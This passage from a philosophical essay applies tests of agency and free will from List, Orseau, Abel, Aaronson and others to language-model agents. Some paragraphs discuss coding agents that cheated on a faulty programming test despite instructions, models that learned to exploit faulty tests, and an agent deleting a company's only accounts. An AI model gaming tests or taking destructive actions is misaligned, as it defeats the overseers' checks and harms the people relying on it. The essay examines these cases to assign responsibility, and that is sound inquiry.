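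List also draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of the word "can". We can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of our bank balance. When someone says that Brutus could have spared Caesar, List takes this to mean that Brutus could have done so in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the position of every particle.

The main objection is that this reflects only our ignorance. Cyr and Gilley imagine a video game in which the picture on the screen could come from either of two states of the code, each leading to a different next scene. The player thinks both scenes are possible, but the code is in only one of those states, so only one scene can follow. They conclude that List can keep the alternatives only by letting part of the past or some of the laws vary, the same concession Lewis had to make. Gebharter (2019), in *Free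 will as a higher-level phenomenon*, reaches a similar result with a probabilistic model, arguing from assumptions List is committed to that physical determinism makes it impossible to do otherwise.

List replies that beliefs and desires also exist only at a higher level, and we do not call them illusions. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the woman's belief is present in whichever brain state she is actually in, while the act she did not perform follows only from the one she was not in. Decision theory may also need only the options she believes she has, since an option she wrongly thinks is open can change her choice too. List has shown that a psychologist can correctly describe her as having two options while a physicist describes her as determined, but he has not shown that she could have taken the other option from the brain state she was actually in.

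List accepts that his view could turn out to be false, since there would be no free will in his sense if psychologists found a deterministic theory of action at the psychological level. Being easy to predict does not by itself threaten free will. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) says that he always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants and that his friends can predict this, but that he still has a choice each time. Whether he has that choice depends on whether the best theory rules out an alcoholic drink or only makes it very unlikely.

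List answers the luck objection by separating what is possible for an agent from what the agent endorses. Martin Luther reportedly said "I can do no other" when he refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have withdrawn it, but not without betraying his convictions. *Two Intuitions about Free Will* (List and Rabinowicz, 2011) likewise describes free choices as ones that agents intentionally endorse rather than pick at random. This works well for Luther, whose reasons all pointed one way, but less well for Alice, who might have endorsed either answer.

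### Where the noise enters

Noise would not change Sapolsky's conclusion, because a random event in the brain is one more thing the person did not control. List also treats physical noise as irrelevant, but because the alternatives in his account would exist without it. Kane and Mitchell need noise as something the agent can use, while according to the luck objection the same noise threatens the agent's control over the choice. In a two-stage account, noise helps the agent while options are coming to mind, but threatens that control once the agent has begun to choose between them.

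Compatibilists can ignore noise as long as reasons still guide the act, so it matters to them where the noise enters. If learning noise makes a woman overvalue the worse of two options and she chooses it, she still acts on the values she has, although the noise has given her a poor reason. If choice noise makes her pick the option she values less, her act no longer follows her own judgement, unless she is deliberately trying it out to learn more. The rats that varied their movements more after poor results show that an animal can also adjust its variability according to results. They partly controlled when and how much their movements varied, even if they did not control any single movement.

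## Applying tests of agency to artificial systems

Computer scientists call almost any program that takes in information and acts on it an agent. Lawyers use the word for somebody who acts on another person's behalf, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes the difference. Neither definition covers whether a language-model agent controls what it does in the way a person might. Philosophers usually mean something more demanding by agency, such as the capacity to steer events towards a goal, and some have proposed tests for it that apply to machines as well as animals.

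### List's three conditions

List tests AI systems for the same three conditions that he looks for in people. The system must have intentional agency, meaning that it acts towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires. It must also have alternative possibilities, meaning that more than one course of action is open to it, and causal control, meaning that its beliefs and goals control which one it takes.

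List tests whether a system meets them by asking whether we explain its behaviour best by assuming that it does. He takes this approach from Daniel Dennett, who held that anything we can usefully predict by treating it as having beliefs and goals has them by definition. List, however, treats a successful explanation only as evidence, just as a driving licence is evidence that its owner can drive. An explanation in terms of goals could therefore work well for a while and still be wrong.

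List does not require indeterministic algorithms. He locates an artificial system's alternatives, like a person's, at the level of goals and options, not logic gates. The objection that such alternatives reflect only our ignorance is harder to dismiss for artificial systems, because engineers can read a program's exact state and work out which option it will take. List does not require unpredictability either, since a system may be easy to predict precisely because it has intelligible reasons.

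Noise matters more to List's third condition. For List, a goal controls an action if the system would not perform the action without the goal, and would perform it again in similar circumstances with the goal. Suppose a coding agent has the goal of making a program faster and deletes a redundant loop. Engineers can remove the goal from its instructions, keep the same random draws and check whether it still deletes the loop. They can then restore the goal and try other random draws. If the agent deletes the loop on only half of those runs, the goal has much weaker control over the deletion. A system can therefore pass List's test with some randomness in its choices, but not too much.

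Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, uses List's conditions to argue that some language-model agents already have "functional free will". His two examples are Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. He argues that we can explain what they do only by assuming that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He does not claim that they are conscious or that they have "physical free will", meaning that their intentions alter physical chains of causes. List dislikes the distinction between functional and physical free will because it makes the functional kind sound second-rate. He does not say whether any current system meets his conditions.

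Martela's claim that no other explanation is viable seems too strong. Voyager's programmers can also explain much of its behaviour by the instructions they gave the language model, which include proposing new tasks for itself. Spitenik, an imaginary drone, shows what a system that met the conditions would be like, but it is not evidence that one exists. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) is more cautious. It concludes that the best language models of the time were not yet agents, but that engineers might create one by building other components around a model. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, would also reserve the word "agent" for something that things can be "up to".

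### Comparing goals with mechanisms

List does not say how to measure which explanation is better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to calculate it. An observer tries to predict a system's actions with two sets of descriptions. One set describes the system as pursuing a goal, and the other as a device that reacts to its inputs by fixed rules. If the goal-based descriptions together gave the observed actions a probability of G, and the mechanical ones gave them a probability of D, then an observer who started out undecided should believe that the system is an agent with a probability of

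G/(G + D).

One test compared goal-based and mechanical descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the goal-based descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. In the mechanical descriptions, each move depended only on what was in front of the triangle and on its last move, also with some chance of error.

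- When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the goal-based descriptions were about 940 times more probable.
- When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, they still won easily. A system can therefore be quite clumsy and count as an agent.
- When it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, they won only if the observer allowed for changes of goal.
- When it ran in circles, the mechanical descriptions were more than 200 million times more probable. They also won when it followed the walls, because "turn when there is a wall in front" covered nearly everything it did.
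- When it moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a probability of 0.92 for a device and 0.08 for an agent.

The result for random movement is less decisive than it looks, because both sets of descriptions predicted the moves badly. Assigning each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would have predicted them better than either set did. The calculation favoured the device only because the comparison was limited to two poor explanations, so on this test unpredictability is not a sign of agency.

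Orseau and colleagues also discuss a neural network that plays the board game Go well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a vast list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

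The answer also depends on which goals the observer considers. The experiment allowed only four, so a triangle whose goal was to stay near the walls would have counted as a device. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

### Choosing a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices of this kind. They start from four properties, taken largely from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that an observer has to make a further decision before judging whether a system has any of them.

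- An agent is an individual, separate from its surroundings. But the physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall that falls over when a wrecking ball hits it does not knock itself down. Researchers can test for this with a causal model, but the result may depend on which variables they put into it.
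- An agent has goals. But we can describe a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. We need some rule for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- An agent adapts. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, one observer may say that it adapts to its inputs, and another that it never changes because it always follows the same rule.

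The pseudo-random generator in a language-model agent illustrates the boundary problem. If we draw the boundary around both the network and the generator, the system picks its own tokens and the choice noise belongs to the agent. If we leave the generator outside, the network only supplies probabilities, and part of the environment picks the tokens, so the noise belongs to the environment.

Abel and colleagues call these decisions arbitrary, but they also suggest that observers might choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains. If some frames do this better than others, the choice is not entirely arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can agree that a car is moving at 50 kilometres an hour relative to the road. Frame-dependence applies to agency in pigeons and people too, so it gives no special reason to doubt agency in machines.

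One strict test of agency requires adaptation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as having "functional agency" if it acts towards an objective, represents how its actions lead to outcomes, and changes its behaviour when that relationship changes. A thermostat fails this test because, if somebody rewired the heating switch to turn on the air conditioning, the thermostat would keep turning on the air conditioning as the room got colder. The definition requires a system to find its own means to a goal, but someone else can set the goal. The paper treats functional agency as a matter of degree and places language models between thermostats and people.

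### Are language-model agents stable enough?

These tests assume that an observer can pick out one system and follow it over time. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that anyone can reliably do this with a language model. They argue that we must be able to tell an agent from its surroundings, recognise it as the same agent within a session and from one session to the next, and describe it without contradiction. Language models make this difficult for four reasons:

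- The model keeps no record of an exchange unless somebody puts that record into its next context.
- Sampling can produce different answers to the same question.
- A small change in wording can produce a very different answer, and a long context can weaken the instructions that gave the agent its character.
- The model deals with the world through text, so a misleading description can change what it does even when nothing else has changed.

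Engineers try to solve these problems by adding memory, tools and planning. Perrier and Bennett reply that a memory only adds text to the input of the same unchanging model. Two agents can also run on one model and share parts of their memories, which makes it unclear whether they are two agents or one.

Sampling is the least convincing of the four reasons. Engineers can turn it off, and with the right software the model then gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question. It would be odd if this change turned a non-agent into an agent. People also choose inconsistently between gambles of similar value, but much less so when one is clearly better. Whether a language model's aims change from run to run therefore matters more than whether its wording does.

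Vaid's experiments with a faulty programming test give some evidence on both sides. The agents that cheated all wrote different code for the same apparent purpose, which suggests a fairly stable aim. But a single accepted cheat in the record more than doubled the rate of cheating, despite instructions not to cheat. That instability is serious for anyone relying on the agent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, however, so an agent built on a language model need not be this sensitive.

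A lack of memory limits what an agent can do over time, but it does not rule out agency in the short term. A person who can no longer form new memories can still act for reasons during a conversation, even if they may not be able to keep a promise the next day. Perrier and Bennett accept that how serious these problems are is largely an empirical question, and they propose measuring how stable an agent's identity is before, during and after its release. This is sensible, because a level of stability that is good enough for an agent that books flights could be too low for one that manages a hospital.

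### Living things

Other critics think that machines lack agency because they are not alive. Kevin Mitchell, who also argued that noise leaves room for free will, connects agency with the way organisms keep themselves alive. An animal must find food and avoid injury to survive, so events can be good or bad for the animal itself. List cites Keith Farnsworth's related argument that present-day robots lack free will mainly because they are not "Kantian wholes". In a Kantian whole, such as a living cell, the parts produce and maintain one another and exist because of the whole they make up.

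On this view, a pigeon and a thermostat both respond to feedback but differ in an important way, because the pigeon needs grain to stay alive. The thermostat's target of 20 degrees matters only to the people in the room, and changing it to 5 degrees would not harm the thermostat. A language-model agent seems closer to the thermostat, since its developers and users supply its goals and keep its computers running.

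But a pigeon did not choose to need grain, since evolution gave it that need. People also sometimes act against their own survival. A hunger striker is plainly an agent, but pursues a goal that their body's self-maintenance opposes. The striker is still a self-maintaining organism, as a defender can reply, but that doesn't explain why self-maintenance is necessary for the act to be theirs.

It is also unclear what a machine would have to do to meet the condition. A robot that found its own power and replaced its worn parts would maintain itself in some respects, though its parts would not produce one another as a cell's do. The living-system objection plausibly explains why things matter to an animal, but it is less convincing as a reason to deny that a machine's goals, wherever they came from, can guide what it does.

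### Copying, rewinding and predicting

Engineers can copy a language-model agent, return it to an earlier state and calculate the probability of everything it might write next, but nobody can do these things with a brain. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asks whether this difference is only a practical one or a difference in kind.

Aaronson, a computer scientist, distinguishes free will from what he calls freedom. A system is free in his sense if no outside observer, using any technology that the laws of physics allow, could learn enough about it without destroying it to give reliable probabilities for what it will do. A radioactive atom isn't free, because physicists can calculate the probability that it will decay in the next minute. A language model that samples its tokens isn't free either, and replacing its pseudo-random generator with a Geiger counter wouldn't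 change that. Noise contributes to this freedom only if nobody can put reliable probabilities on it.

No one knows whether a brain is free in this sense. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out any device that perfectly copies unknown quantum states. If a chaotic process amplified such microscopic details until they affected decisions, perhaps no one could copy a brain well enough to predict it. Aaronson accepts that his picture would be false if brains turned out to be as predictable as computers with random-number generators. He is sceptical of it himself, but presents it as worth testing.

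He thinks predictability matters because a machine that could perfectly predict Alice would be hard to distinguish from a second Alice. He imagines "faxing" her to Mars by scanning her and sending a complete description to a machine that builds a new body. If the original Alice is still on Earth afterwards, it is unclear which of the two is Alice, or whether destroying one would be murder. These are real puzzles about identity, but they do not show that Alice's choices are not her own. If somebody secretly scanned her last night without affecting her, she still decided this morning for the same reasons she would have had without the scan.

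Aaronson's 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* gives a different reason for thinking that copying matters. He argues that AI never really "commits" to anything because it is "rewindable and repeatable and reproducible". When he generates a poem he likes, he knows he could refresh the page and get a thousand others just as good. A person has time to make only a few works, so choosing one means giving up others.

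This may well explain why people value human art more, but it applies less to agents that act in the world. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of its accounts, engineers can return the agent to its earlier state but cannot recover the accounts. Aaronson admits that his argument is in a sense unfair to AI. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, called it "odd" to link human specialness to being impossible to copy or predict.

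### Four systems compared

The table applies five of these tests to a thermostat, a random-number generator, a pigeon trained to peck for grain, and a language-model agent with tools. Some of the entries are uncertain.

| Test | Thermostat | Random-number generator | Trained pigeon | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best explained by goals, options and control | No | No | Depends on the task | Plausibly, for some |
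| Goals predict better than mechanism | Nearly a tie | No | Depends on the task | Often |
| Adapts when its actions have new effects | No | No | Yes | Yes, within limits |
| Maintains itself as a living thing | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nobody could give reliable probabilities | No | No | Unknown | No |

The thermostat comes closest to passing when we compare goals with mechanisms. List would still not call it an agent, because he attributes agency only when doing so clearly improves the explanation. He says the same of a simple chess computer, which we can describe either as choosing the best move or as following a rule that assigns one move to each position.

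The random-number generator fails every test, though it is the hardest of the four to predict from output alone. If it is pseudo-random, an observer who knows its program and seed can predict every number, which strengthens the case for calling it a device. If its numbers come from radioactive decay, neither a mechanical description nor a goal predicts them individually.

It is hard to say whether the pigeon is an agent. When an experimenter moves the grain from the red key to the white one, the bird switches keys, and "it wants grain" explains both the old behaviour and the new. But thousands of pecks after the food has stopped are hard to explain as a sensible way of getting grain. Some mechanical models also predict animals' choices very well, such as the tiny networks that carried only one or two numbers from trial to trial. If a pigeon were equally simple to model, List's rule would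 give us little reason to call it an agent in that task. The bird may have shown more agency outside the chamber, where it had more choices.

The complete mechanical description of a language-model agent contains billions of numbers, and a reader can learn very little from it. The reader may predict the agent's broad behaviour much better from a short description of its aims. But complexity alone does not justify describing a system by its aims. The weather is also too complicated to follow in every detail, and attributing goals to a storm does not improve the forecast.

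These tests measure different things, so whether the pigeon or the language-model agent ranks higher depends on which test is used. The pigeon ranks higher if agency requires a living body. If the test is how much goals and beliefs help to explain behaviour, a language-model agent working through a long task may rank above a pigeon choosing between two keys.

### The parity argument

People sometimes argue that a language model isn't an agent because it does what its training made it do, so its choices are really its developers' choices. If this argument works, it also counts against agency in animals and people. The consequences of a pigeon's past pecks shaped how it pecks now, and parents, teachers and other people's approval shaped what a person wants. Nobody chose their genes or first surroundings. We must either accept that something with such a history can be an agent or explain why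 training is different.

List makes a similar argument about parts. Computers and brains both consist of components that understand nothing, and Dennett described people as "made of mindless robots and nothing else". Mindless parts therefore rule out agency in computers only if they also rule it out in people.

Developers have far more control over a model than any parent has over a child, because they can test the model, change its training and try again until they like the result. Two other differences between training and upbringing that might seem to matter are less clear. Like developers, animal trainers and some parents train for their own purposes. An animal's behaviour also helps to produce its own history, as it did for the flies in the maze, and the same is true of a language model when developers reward the answers it writes, though not when it first learns to predict other people's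 text.

A more important difference is that people can make lasting changes to themselves after their upbringing. A person who notices that it left them with a bad habit may gradually change it. A language model with fixed weights can recognise and correct a mistake during a conversation, but the correction disappears with the context unless somebody saves it. This limits the model's ability to revise its own character. The limit comes from how these systems work at present, not from their having been trained, since developers could let the weights keep changing after release.

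The parity argument won't persuade someone who denies agency to everyone. Baum, following Skinner, made the denial of agency central to radical behaviourism, and could accept that neither a person nor a language model has any. The argument also can't show that any particular machine is an agent. A thermostat has a history too, since engineers designed and adjusted it, but that history doesn't determine whether it is an agent. The argument removes one reason for denying that a system is an agent, but we still need evidence about what the system can do.

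### Consciousness, moral status and responsibility

Even good evidence of agency would not show that a machine is conscious. List treats free will, including the agency it requires, as something an outside observer can describe, while consciousness is a matter of what it is like, if anything, to be the system. He thinks a system could in principle pursue goals without feeling anything, and a being could have experiences without being able to act. Some philosophers disagree because they hold that nothing can really have goals or beliefs unless it is conscious.

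Whether something has moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake, is a separate question from whether it is an agent. On the common view that it depends on being able to suffer, a newborn baby has full moral status despite having very little control over what it does, and an efficient AI agent that feels nothing would have none. On this view, passing a test of agency is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral status.

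Passing List's test of agency is not enough for responsibility. He says that a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought, which most animals are not, even if some of them choose and control their actions. In Aalto University's statement *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela likewise says that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. According to the statement, responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself".

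The word "move" is misleading because one party can become responsible without making another less so. If a manager orders an employee to falsify accounts and the employee willingly complies, they can both be fully to blame. List compares AI systems with companies, which he also regards as agents. Holding an AI system responsible would not clear its developers, just as holding a company responsible for fraud does not clear the directors who planned it.

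Tracing a model's act to its training can show that the developers helped to cause the act. Suppose they rewarded the model for passing tests, some of which were faulty, and it learned to exploit such faults. Their choice of rewards contributed to any later cheating. Whether they are to blame depends on whether they could have foreseen the problem and what they could reasonably have done about it.

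Developers can be responsible for an agent's act without having foreseen that particular act. A manufacturer who knows that one in 10,000 of its brakes will fail is responsible for the failures, even if nobody could tell which brakes would fail. Similarly, developers who know that an agent cheats on 7% of certain tasks have a duty to fix it or warn its users, even if sampling makes each case unpredictable. If testing would have revealed the rate and they did not test, not knowing it is a poor excuse.

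Other people may share the responsibility. The user may have written the faulty test, and the company running the agent may have given it access to files it did not need. List discusses Sven Nyholm's view that we should regard robots as collaborating with the people who start, supervise and manage them. He replies that a system can still exercise its own agency after somebody has started it, much as an animal does after waking from hibernation. Both views could be right about the same agent. A complete record of its instructions, training and actions would help investigators work out what each person contributed.
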